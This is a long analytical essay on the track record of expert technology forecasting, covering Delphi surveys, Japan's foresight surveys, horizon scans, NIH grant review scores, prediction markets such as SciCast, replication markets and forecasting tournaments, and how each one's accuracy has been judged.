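The panel's median forecast of world population in 2000 was 5.1 billion, about 17% below the actual figure. Simply extrapolating growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the early 1960s, would have given around 6.4 billion, about 5% too high. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's forecast was well below the extrapolated trend. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected it to happen much too soon.

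### Japan's surveys

Japan has the longest record. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports how the topics of the first five national surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, had turned out by the end of 2009. The surveys covered 4,320 topics in total and had 1,300 to 2,500 respondents each. NISTEP, which runs the surveys, had set up twelve expert panels for its ninth round, and these panels judged about 70% of the topics fully or partially realised.

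This is often quoted as an accuracy rate, but the panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one. Yokoo explains that it was often hard to say in which year a topic had become reality. A topic expected to become reality in 1985 counts as a success even if it did so in 2005.

"Partially realised" is also a broad category. For example, one topic in the fifth survey was that human efforts would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, with an expected date of 2016. The panels judged this partially realised by the end of 2009.

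The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), compared the surveys twenty years after each was conducted. By then, 28% of the first survey's topics had been fully realised, compared with 10% of the fifth's. The topics had changed, so this drop does not necessarily mean that Japanese experts had become worse forecasters. Respondents expected 24% of the first survey's topics to be realised within ten years, but only 2% of the fifth's. Later surveys also had more topics about how widely people would use a technology, which judges tended to mark as partly realised because use depends on social conditions.

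NISTEP later paid the same institute to grade 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. According to its *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), staff first looked for press releases and news reports, then sent the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of the forecasting exercise made the final decisions. They again judged about 70% of the topics to have been realized, including partial successes. Using documents is an improvement, but the final judges were still close to the surveys they were judging.

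In four surveys from 1977 to 1992, experts always predicted that a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading was 15 to 21 years away. In 1977 they expected it by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by 1999 or 2003, depending on which panel's list the topic was in, in 1987 by 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. Cloning, by contrast, came sooner than most recent forecasts had suggested. Respondents to the sixth survey, which took place shortly before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells in 2015. The respondents of 1971 had come much closer on a similar topic, with a date of 2000.

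### Who decides what counts as right

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking). Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as correct, and about 45% met that standard. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in all other fields.

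Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, re-examined the result for Open Philanthropy and accepted Albright's grades, but asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, for a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the first 100 were likelier than that. If they had put 90% on each of the first 100, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser adds that this doesn't show whether they did better or worse than their contemporaries would have, because nobody asked other experts about the same list in 1967.

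Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much more favorable result. Ten senior Army scientists graded 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller. With partial credit allowed, the average score was 0.76. A forecast counted as entirely true if any developed country had tested a working system, put one on sale or fielded one experimentally by 2020.

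That rule is lenient because it sets no earliest date. One forecast from 1996 was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had a stealthy cruise missile, the AGM-129. The list also contains near opposites, such as a forecast that electromagnetic guns would operate on aircraft and another that they would not be available, so one of the two was almost bound to be right. However, Kott and Perconti also made forecasts harder to meet by removing the forecasters' caveats, which turned "possible if research succeeds" into a flat prediction. Both held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, and their graders also worked for the Army, so everyone involved had some stake in the idea that long-range military forecasts are useful.

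The table shows how much the rule can matter when the forecasts stay the same. For the third row, the futurist Andy Hines graded Kahn and Wiener's list alone.

| Forecasts | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's first survey, after 20 years | 28% fully realised | 64% at least partly |
| Japan's fifth survey, after about 20 years | 10% fully realised | 68% at least partly |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 | 49% clearly occurred | 74% occurred or came close |
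| Military forecasts for 2020 | 73% rated more than half true | 89% a promising direction for research |

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports the strictest test. A forecast passed only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 passed only if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of those eleven or more years ahead, even though the longer-range forecasts had wider windows.

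Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with this 14%, but the two figures measure different things. A 1996 forecast for 2020 would pass the test used by Fye and colleagues only if the technology arrived between about 2013 and 2027, so it would fail if the technology arrived in 2001. Kott and Perconti also describe TechCast, a long-running forecasting project that reported typical errors of three years in one direction and one in the other at a ten-year horizon. By those numbers, most of its forecasts would pass the 30% test. But TechCast validated its own forecasts and had to judge when a technology reached 30% adoption, which leaves some latitude.

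In a 1981 Delphi survey on mental health care, the panel sorted 18 scenarios into nine that would happen by 2011 and nine that would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Guessing would do that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill, but the design is better than most because it gave the experts as many chances to say no as yes.

### Why forecasts about computing did best

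In several of these records, forecasts about computing and information did better than the rest. Fye and colleagues found this for computers and robots. The military forecasts averaged 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. In Japan, information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy did poorly.

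Albright's explanation is that the cost and capability of computers were already following steady trends in 1967, so forecasters could see where they were going. This is probably right, but steadiness can't be the whole explanation. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, plots the destructive energy of direct-fire weapons (those that fire at visible targets), from longbows to tanks, and finds that it has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. Yet military forecasts were least accurate for these weapons, at 0.50. Many of those forecasts concerned lasers and electromagnetic guns, and the trend in destructive energy doesn't predict when those would arrive.

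The speed of the trend also matters, because misjudging how much performance an application will need causes a smaller error in the forecast date when performance improves quickly. A tenfold misjudgment is about 3.3 doublings. The forecast will then be wrong by about seven years for computer chips, whose performance doubles every two years, and by 50 years for a technology whose performance doubles every 15 years.

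Demand is a weaker explanation. Doctors and patients badly wanted an HIV vaccine, which Japan's experts expected by 2003, but the obstacle was technical. Yokoo found that topics experts rated as unimportant were generally less likely to be realised, with information technology the main exception. Kott and Perconti tried to exclude demand by grading whether a system worked, not whether armies had bought it, and the advantage remained. Their rule doesn't exclude demand completely, because demand still affects which systems get research money.

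Vague wording probably contributed to Albright's 80%. Among the best-rated of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were "pervasive business use of computers" and cheap high-capacity communication "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A lenient judge would find it much harder to count human hibernation for months or years, one of the worst-rated forecasts, as correct. Forecasters did better when they named a function than when they named a device. In 1971, Japan's experts foresaw booking travel and searching foreign databases over a network, but in 1992 they expected the international network to be ISDN, a digital telephone standard that other technology overtook. Wording can't explain everything, since computing also did better under the dated test of Fye and colleagues, who could not explain the advantage from their data. To measure the effect of wording, researchers could ask people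 who don't know the outcomes to rate how specific and daring each old forecast was, then compare success rates across fields for forecasts with similar ratings.

### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, because expert methods produced the most forecasts that eventually came true. Quantitative methods came closest on the date. The experts' forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have made them more accurate.

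In the other records, too, experts were better at predicting whether a technology would arrive than when. Japan's experts correctly predicted cloning but got its date wrong, and RAND's panels correctly predicted machine translation but expected it decades too early. This pattern is partly a product of the scoring, because a forecast without a deadline, like Clarivate's Nobel picks, can never be finally scored as wrong. Experts also choose what to predict, and tend to name things that laboratories are already working on. To show that they can predict whether a technology will arrive, they would have to give low probabilities to the ones that never did.

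Most of these studies also leave out technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work, because an army can suffer as much from a weapon it never imagined as from one it expected too soon. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged in 1964 that a study like theirs could not uncover unanticipated breakthroughs.

### Repairing an expert survey

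The RAND space panel agreed closely on events in the following 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. The panel was in effect forecasting the American and Soviet space budgets, and its forecasts went wrong when the money stopped. A forecaster can correct for this by asking experts for separate dates with and without the programme, and asking people who don't work on it for the chance of funding. If experts see a 60% chance of success by 2035 with funding and 10% without, and outsiders put the chance of funding at 30%, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%. Gordon and Helmer did the first of these with their weapons panel, which gave dates under current policy and under a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait.

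Poor wording can lead experts to answer different questions and makes their answers harder to grade. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, but feared that legalistic phrasing would put people off. An easy fix is to write down the threshold, deadline and judge for each question, then have two outsiders grade a few imagined outcomes before the survey goes out. If they disagree, the question needs rewriting.

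Clearer wording can bring experts closer to agreement without making them right. When the RAND item on intelligent machines was vague, the middle half of the answers extended to "never". After two rounds of rewording, the item was about a machine that could read and answer an IQ test, and the range had narrowed to 1984–2000. No machine could do this by 2000.

Agreement among experts can grow for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In Japan's 2019 survey, NISTEP counted 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second, so the range of answers may narrow partly because of who drops out. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that the second round moved the expected date two or three years later for about 20% of topics, but that alone doesn't show that the later dates were better. Experts also read the same news. The science journalist Koiwai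 (小岩井, 2026) notes that a portable infection sensor scored 1.00 for importance in 2019 and 1.44 in 2021, after the pandemic began.

Organisers of expert surveys should publish the first-round answers and the dissenters' reasons alongside the final median, and later score both rounds against what happened. Gordon and Helmer regretted not pressing dissenters harder for their reasons. Yokoo blames the use of the median for the failure to foresee cloning, because it may have hidden a minority who did foresee it. Only the median was recorded, so nobody can now check whether such a minority existed.

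## Picking topics and projects by panel

A Delphi survey can only put dates on topics that somebody has already listed. Expert panels choose most of those topics, and most of the research proposals that get funded. A panel that lists a technology or funds a project is betting that it will matter more than the alternatives. These bets usually come without a date or a probability, so they are harder to score than survey answers.

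### How a horizon scan makes its list

The conservation biologist William Sutherland at Cambridge University has led a horizon scan every year since 2009. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) traces the idea to 2006, when President George W. Bush announced a biofuels programme and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental harms, and Sutherland thought they could have foreseen the issue if anyone had been looking.

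*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the current procedure. Each of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers put forward two to five little-known developments that might affect wildlife within five to ten years. They drew on their own research and asked their contacts, reaching about 700 people in all. The organisers received 96 suggestions, removed six about current funding politics, merged two pairs of duplicates and sent the remaining 88 to the panel.

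Each panellist then privately scored every item from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers sent the items out in three orders, because people tire towards the end of a long list. They turned the scores into ranks and treated an item as too well known if more than 55% of the panel had heard of it, although panellists could argue for keeping one. That left 35 items. Before a workshop in September 2025, each panellist studied four or five items suggested by others. The panel discussed all 35 and scored each again, and the 15 with the best median ranks made the final list.

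Using ranks corrects for panellists who score everything high, and taking the median limits any one person's influence. If five panellists rank an item 5th, 8th, 9th, 10th and 80th, its median rank is 9 but its average rank is about 22. But the median can hide a well-founded minority view, as it may have done with cloning in Japan's surveys.

Because of the novelty rule, the scan is not a list of the most important developments. The 2026 scan left out cuts to science budgets because everybody in conservation already knew about them. The scan costs no more than £9,000 a year by Sutherland and Ockendon's account, so a few useful warnings could justify it even if most items came to nothing.

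### What happened to the items on the lists

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) is the most critical check of a technology list. Funk examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* named in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005. The editors had consulted leading experts and promised that these technologies would soon have a profound impact on the economy. Funk tested this claim by looking up sales, mostly for 2015. Four technologies had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. For seven others, including "enviromatics" and "untangling code", Funk found no sales figures and judged the terms too vague to check.

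Funk also found eight technologies that the magazine never picked, which reached the market after 2003 and had sales above $10 billion, including smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion). The magazine's precision was 4 out of 33 checkable picks, or 12%. Its recall was at most 4 out of 12, and probably lower, because Funk collected the misses from the business press and did not try to make a complete list.

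Funk blames the choice of experts. Many of the picks sound like university research fields, such as glycomics and metabolomics, while the misses were products. All four hits and all eight misses became practical because chips or internet connections kept getting cheaper and faster, so Funk recommends watching those trends and asking what they will make affordable. This fits with expert surveys, where computing forecasts have a better record. But Funk derived the rule from the successes it explains, and nobody has tested it on a list drawn up in advance.

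Sales in 2015 are also a harsh test. RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, was on the 2004 list. Its discoverers won a Nobel prize in 2006, but the first drug based on it reached the US market only in 2018. Natural language processing, a 2001 pick with sales of $1–5 billion in Funk's data, led to the chatbots of the 2020s. Grid computing, from the 2003 list, was a forerunner of cloud computing, which Funk counts as a miss for the magazine. Funk argues that a forecast is of little use if it takes more than 10 or 15 years to come true. That is a fair standard for an editor who wrote "soon", but less fair for a funder of basic research. Funk also compares the magazine unfavourably with Kahn and Wiener, but the people who graded their forecasts asked only whether an innovation had occurred by 2000, not whether it had a market of $10 billion.

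The conservation scan looks much better, though its own organisers did the checking. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) followed the first scan's 15 topics through scientific papers and the news media. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread prominence and effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. No shop or restaurant yet sold meat grown from cells in 2019, so media attention must have contributed a good deal to synthetic meat's rating.

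There is no baseline for judging the 11 successes out of 15. The organisers could create one from their own records by having graders also score the items that narrowly missed the final list, without telling them which items had been selected. If the rejected items did as well, the discussion and voting added nothing to the initial search for candidates.

The 2026 scan's review of six issues from 2016 shows how generous a retrospective can be. Its organisers say that one issue, the rise of artificial superintelligence, has developed rapidly, but their evidence is ordinary AI that identifies species and processes recordings. Another issue was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which an international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents for at least 16 years. A strict scorer would mark this warning as wrong, although it may have been the most useful item on the list. The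 organisers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a scan affected what happened next. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes the aim as preparedness rather than accuracy, which is reasonable but leaves no way to show that a scan has failed.

Health services need to predict which new technologies will matter so that they can budget for them. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared the impact predictions of the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre with expert opinion three to five years later. The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that proved important and had correctly passed over 73% of the rest. But only 14% of the technologies it flagged proved important, because few new technologies do.

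Those percentages imply that about 6% of the technologies mattered, so a flag raised the chance from 6% to 14%, but the sample was tiny. The published ranges are consistent with a total of seven important technologies, of which the centre caught five while raising about 31 false alarms. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure here, because a rule of never flagging anything would have been right about 94% of the time, against 73% for the centre, yet would have caught none of the important technologies. Simpson and colleagues also caution that a good warning may reduce the impact it predicted, because the centre exists partly to help control the spread of new technologies.

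Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, reported on a panel that in 2001 predicted innovations in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years. In 2017 different clinicians judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or "directionally correct", and found three breakthroughs that the panel had not predicted. "Directionally correct" is a soft standard, but using separate judges and looking for omissions both improve on most checks of expert surveys.

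### Grant review as a forecast

A review panel that ranks proposals is predicting which will produce the best research. At NIH, one to three members of a committee of scientists read and score each application. The committee drops the weakest 40–50% without discussion and debates the rest, which every member then scores anonymously. NIH converts each application's average score into a percentile, where 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out.

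The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested these scores in 2015 on 137,215 projects that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Grants that scored about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. The gap was wider for exceptional work, with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%. On average, then, the panels knew something that the applicant's CV did not reveal.

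A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse.

| | Li and Agha | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Funded grants | 137,215 | 102,740 |
| Scores included | All | 20 or better |
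| Adjusted for year, field and applicant's record | Yes | No |
| Question | Do better scores go with better results on average? | Can a score separate strong grants from weak ones? |
| Main finding | 15% fewer citations for a score ten points worse | Scores explain about 1% of the variation in citations |

When one grant from the more cited half was paired with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

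Part of the disagreement comes from the range of scores. Any measure looks less predictive when most of the poor cases are missing, and Li and Agha's data included some old grants with scores that would have no chance of funding today. But range cannot be the main reason, because Li and Agha found the relationship between scores and outcomes was steepest among the very best scores.

The two teams mostly measured different things. Fang and colleagues also found that each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point gap is therefore a difference of 96 citations, which is large given that the average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291. But individual grants vary so widely, with a standard deviation of about 600 citations, that percentile scores explain less than 1% of the variation. The average advantage is small for any single grant but still adds up over thousands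 of them.

Fang and colleagues also report no significant difference between neighbouring scores once the score was 3 or worse, but their test had little chance of detecting one. With about 5,000 grants at each score, chance alone moves the difference between neighbouring averages by about 12 citations, more than the 9.6 they were looking for. On the other hand, they could not adjust for the year of the award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH became more selective, so part of their slope probably arises because newer grants had both better scores and more citations.

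They also cite two smaller NIH studies that found no link. One covered just over 400 grants, but a study needs about 1,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a relationship this weak. The other covered 1,492, so its result is harder to dismiss.

### The proposals nobody funded

Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, and rejected proposals usually have no results to compare. A panel that funds 15 of 100 proposals and gets six breakthroughs could be excellent or no better than a lottery, depending on the 85 it rejected. If four of those would have led to breakthroughs, the panel's success rate was 40%, while the rejected proposals' would have been about 5%. If 34 would have, the rate would have been 40% in both groups.

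Some rejected applicants do the work anyway with other money. Their results don't show how rejected projects would have done with the grant, because less money may have made the work worse, and those who found another funder were probably stronger than those who gave up. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, since better scores went with better results among funded grants. That is plausible, but it assumes that the pattern continues below the funding line, where there are no data. However, they also found that the roughly 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, which NIH staff had funded as exceptions, did better than their scores implied. Staff presumably picked these because they looked promising, so they do not represent rejected applications either.

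Famous rejections such as Katalin Karikó's aren't enough to calculate the miss rate, the share of proposed breakthroughs that panels turned down. Willis also lists James Allison's work on cancer immunotherapy and Stanley Prusiner's on prions, proteins that spread disease without DNA, as breakthroughs that struggled for funding or recognition at first. Such stories provide a few examples of missed breakthroughs, but not the total number that applicants proposed.

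### Spreading money or concentrating it

Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that NIH then choose among them at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. *Research Funding* argues for a modified lottery at greater length and describes review within the top 20% as barely better than chance.

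The figures allow a rough estimate of how many citations would be lost by awarding grants by lottery. Suppose NIH can fund half of the applications in the top 20%. The better-scoring half averages about five points better than a random half. That difference corresponds to about 8% more citations at Li and Agha's rate, or about 16% using the unadjusted slope from Fang and colleagues. The loss is modest, and a lottery would spare reviewers from debating fine distinctions, but they would still have to read the applications to identify the top 20%.

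The loss would be larger for breakthroughs. Li and Agha estimate that a grant scored near 0 produces 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than one scored near 10. An average grant produces about 0.05 such papers. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference is only 0.0004. If extreme citations are a fair marker of breakthroughs, panels can recognise a few outstanding proposals but can barely rank the rest. A sensible rule would fund the top few percent and draw lots among the other good proposals.

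Even a panel that predicts well may be wrong to concentrate its money. Suppose proposal A has a 10% chance of a breakthrough with one grant and 13% with two, while proposal B has an 8% chance with one. A second grant for A adds three percentage points and a first grant for B adds eight, so the funder should support both, although A is the better proposal. Concentration makes sense when B's chance is below 3%, or when a project, such as a particle accelerator, needs a minimum sum to work at all. The funder therefore needs to know how much the odds improve with extra money. Review scores don't measure this, but Willis's proposed trial would, by giving extra money to a random half of the flagged topics.

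A lottery also provides some of the missing evidence, because chance rather than the score decides who gets the money. NIH could go further and fund a random sample of the applications it would normally reject. If 5% of ordinary grants led to a major result and only 2% of the grants in this sample did, NIH would need to fund about 600 normally rejected applications to detect the difference reliably. NIH made roughly 4,700 awards a year of the kind that Li and Agha studied, so 600 grants spread over five years would be less than 3% of those awards.

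## Running prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

Reviewers on a grant panel lose nothing when a project they backed fails, and gain little from being right about one that the others rejected. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained more broadly that academics earn jobs and grants by telling their peers a good story, whether or not it turns out to be true. He proposed that scientists bet on disputed claims and that everyone else treat the betting odds as the field's current opinion. A funder who wanted an answer would put money into a market on the question instead of choosing a team to study it.

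In Hanson's example, a foundation spends millions subsidising bets on whether the electron neutrino, a very light particle, has a mass above 0.1 electronvolts, and the price implies a 4% chance that it does. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and concludes that the chance is no more than 0.1%. It keeps the result secret and bets against a high mass until the price has fallen to 2.5%. It then publishes, starts selling those bets when the price reaches 0.7%, and makes $400,000.

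The laboratory needs much more money than the story suggests. It buys contracts against a high mass for about 96.8 cents each on average and sells them for about 99.3. To make $400,000 at a profit of 2.5 cents per contract, it has to spend about $15 million on roughly 16 million contracts. Disproving an unlikely claim earns little relative to the money spent because the price already reflects most of the doubt.

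### How a program sets the price

An ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers. If few people trade, someone with useful information may find nobody to trade with and give up. Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and always takes the other side. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, describe the most common version, the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to x receives

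b × ln(x/p) if the event happens, and
b × ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

One of the two is always negative, and that is the trader's possible loss. The number b sets how much a trader must risk to move the price.

SciCast, a market that George Mason University ran for IARPA, let traders bet on whether Amazon would deliver packages by drone by the end of 2017. In January 2014 the price was slightly above 50%, according to the university's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014). Suppose the price was exactly 50%, b was 100 points, and a trader believed the true chance was 70%.

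| Trader moves the price to | Gain if Amazon delivers | Loss if it does not | Expected gain, given a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.2 | 22.3 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 33.6 | 51.1 | 8.2 |
| 80% | 47.0 | 91.6 | 5.4 |

The trader does best by moving the price to 70%, so the rule rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does. This means buying about 85 contracts for 51 points, with each contract worth one point if Amazon delivers. The price rises from 0.50 to 0.70 during the purchase, averaging 0.60.

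If a second trader then moves the price back from 70% to 60% and Amazon delivers, the second trader loses 15.4 points and the first gains 33.6. The program pays out 18.2 points, the same as it would have paid one trader for moving the price straight from 50% to 60%. Its total cost depends only on the first and last prices. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, that cost can't exceed b × ln 2, or 69 points here, so a sponsor knows the largest possible subsidy in advance. A small b limits the subsidy but lets one careless trader swing the price, while a large b needs many well-funded traders before the price is informative.

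### SciCast

In 2003, DARPA cancelled a planned prediction market on events in the Middle East after senators condemned it as a way to bet on terrorism. SciCast, a later market, covered science and technology instead. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that SciCast had more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions.

Most of the questions concerned milestones and products. IARPA's examples include whether a DARPA programme would enter its third phase by June 2015, what Google's smart glasses would cost, and when someone would demonstrate a working graphene antenna, which is the only one of the three that comes close to a breakthrough.

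SciCast's main novelty was letting people link questions. Suppose traders think there is a 40% chance that regulators will permit delivery drones, and that Amazon has a 50% chance of delivering by drone with permission and a 5% chance without. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. An engineer who knows drones but not regulators can raise the 50% to 80%. The program then raises the overall chance to 35% and leaves the 40% alone. The engineer wins if regulators give permission and Amazon delivers, loses if they give permission and Amazon doesn't, and breaks even if they refuse.

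A funder could use the same method to ask how likely a project is to succeed with and without a grant. But the difference between the two prices would not measure the grant's effect. If managers fund only projects that look promising, traders will expect funded projects to do well even if the grants achieve nothing.

IARPA reported that independent testing found SciCast's accuracy "exceeds current accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%", but it did not name the benchmarks. One of them may have been a coin toss. *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets* (2018), by Charles Twardy, who led the project, later reported an average error of 0.3 on 619 completed questions, which is 40% lower than the 0.5 for a coin toss. Neither source connects the two 40% figures.

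A coin toss would be a very weak benchmark, because most questions of the form "will this happen by that date?" end in a no. If one in five of SciCast's questions had ended in a yes, someone who always answered 20% would have had an average error of 0.32, almost as low as the market's. The figure is the same whether Twardy's "error" means the absolute gap between forecast and outcome or the older form of the Brier score, which is twice the size of the one used here.

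Twardy also reports an error of 0.1 with prizes. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) describe a four-month contest that paid $2,250 in shopping credit to each of the 15 most accurate participants and $225 to each of the next 135. A fall from 0.3 to 0.1 would be a very large effect for about $64,000 in prizes. But questions answered during a contest may have been easier or closer to their deadlines, and only a trial that assigned prizes at random could rule this out.

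SciCast closed in June 2015, when IARPA's two-year programme ended. Its organisers hoped to reopen it that autumn with a new sponsor, but never did. The longer questions therefore went unscored, including the one about Amazon, which would have been hard to settle anyway because it was worded in two ways. Laskey and colleagues worded it as whether Amazon would deliver its "first package" by drone, which Amazon did in December 2016, when it flew a parcel to a customer near Cambridge, England, in a small trial. In the university's announcement, the question was about "commercial package delivery", and a trial with a handful of customers hardly qualifies.

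### Betting on whether findings replicate

The best evidence that researchers can forecast results by trading comes from replication markets. A team announces that it will repeat a set of published experiments with new participants. Before the results come in, other researchers each receive $50 or $100 to trade contracts that pay $1 if a finding replicates. Replicating usually means showing a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Trading lasts about two weeks.

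Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, pool results from four replication projects in psychology, economics and social science. Counting a final price above 50% as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the markets were right for 76 of 104 findings (73%). A survey was right for 68 of 103 (66%). Roughly half of findings replicate in projects like these, so both methods did clearly better than guessing. The markets were right about only about eight more findings than the survey, which is cheaper, so a funder might reasonably choose the survey.

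Viganola and colleagues then gave forecasters a harder task. In DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme (NGS2), researchers used an online game to test theories of what motivates groups to innovate, and forecasters predicted which of 22 new hypotheses the data would support. More than 50 people signed up, but only 39 traded. The average price was 58%, which implies about 13 supported hypotheses, but the data supported six. The price was on the right side of 50% for 11 of the 22, no better than chance. The market's Brier score was 0.275, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

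The average price was 65% for the supported hypotheses and 56% for the others, so the traders had some knowledge, and their main fault was optimism. The market was also thin enough for the last few trades to distort the final prices. When Viganola and colleagues used average prices from the second half of trading instead, the forecasts became more accurate than the survey's.

Replications may be easier to predict than new hypotheses partly because forecasters can see how strong the original evidence was, and a result that barely reached significance is less likely to hold up. Forecasters judging a new hypothesis have no original result to look at.

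DARPA's SCORE programme, which began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026, tested replication forecasts on a much larger scale. Two teams assessed 3,000 published papers. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before giving probabilities. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when checked against 37 replications, Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%, a difference of about two papers. Both teams gave a randomly chosen replicable finding a higher probability than a non-replicable one about 76% of the time.

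The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates of 76% and 78%, but using each team's best-performing measure inflates both. It also reports that 49% of the 164 papers that SCORE tried to replicate held up. Calling every paper unreliable would therefore have been right about half the time, so the human forecasts were informative. Expertise may matter less than one would expect. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), also from SCORE, found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and experienced forecasters who judged claims from COVID-19 research.

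Breakthroughs are much harder to predict than replication results. In a replication project, a team has already agreed to run the test, the answer arrives within months, and about half of the findings replicate. Breakthroughs are rare, so a crowd would have the same problem with false alarms as the citation detectors. If one claim in 100 were a breakthrough and a crowd sorted 73% of cases correctly, fewer than 3% of the claims it picked would be breakthroughs. A market can also only cover claims that somebody has thought to list.

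### Tournaments, polls and analysts' reports

Forecasting tournaments involve no trading, so the organisers combine the participants' probabilities themselves. The best-known tournament was IARPA's contest on world events, which the Good Judgment Project won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best combinations were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the simple average of people who worked alone without training by 60%, and other teams by 40%. The 86.2% figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because it counts every day a question stayed open, including the last days, when the answer was often obvious.

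Much of the skill lay in combining the answers. The project's algorithms gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%. They did this because each forecaster knows only some of the evidence and is rightly cautious, which makes the average too cautious. One common formula replaces p with pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The right value of a has to be estimated from past questions of the same kind, and science questions with known answers are scarce.

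Choosing the forecasters seems to matter more than choosing between a market and a poll. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared the two with more than 1,300 people on 147 questions. Small groups of people with the best earlier records beat groups three times as large, and this gap was much larger than the gap between markets and polls. The same research found that an automated market maker beat an ordinary exchange, most clearly when there were few traders. A funder with 50 willing specialists might therefore score them on short-term questions first, then rely on the best.

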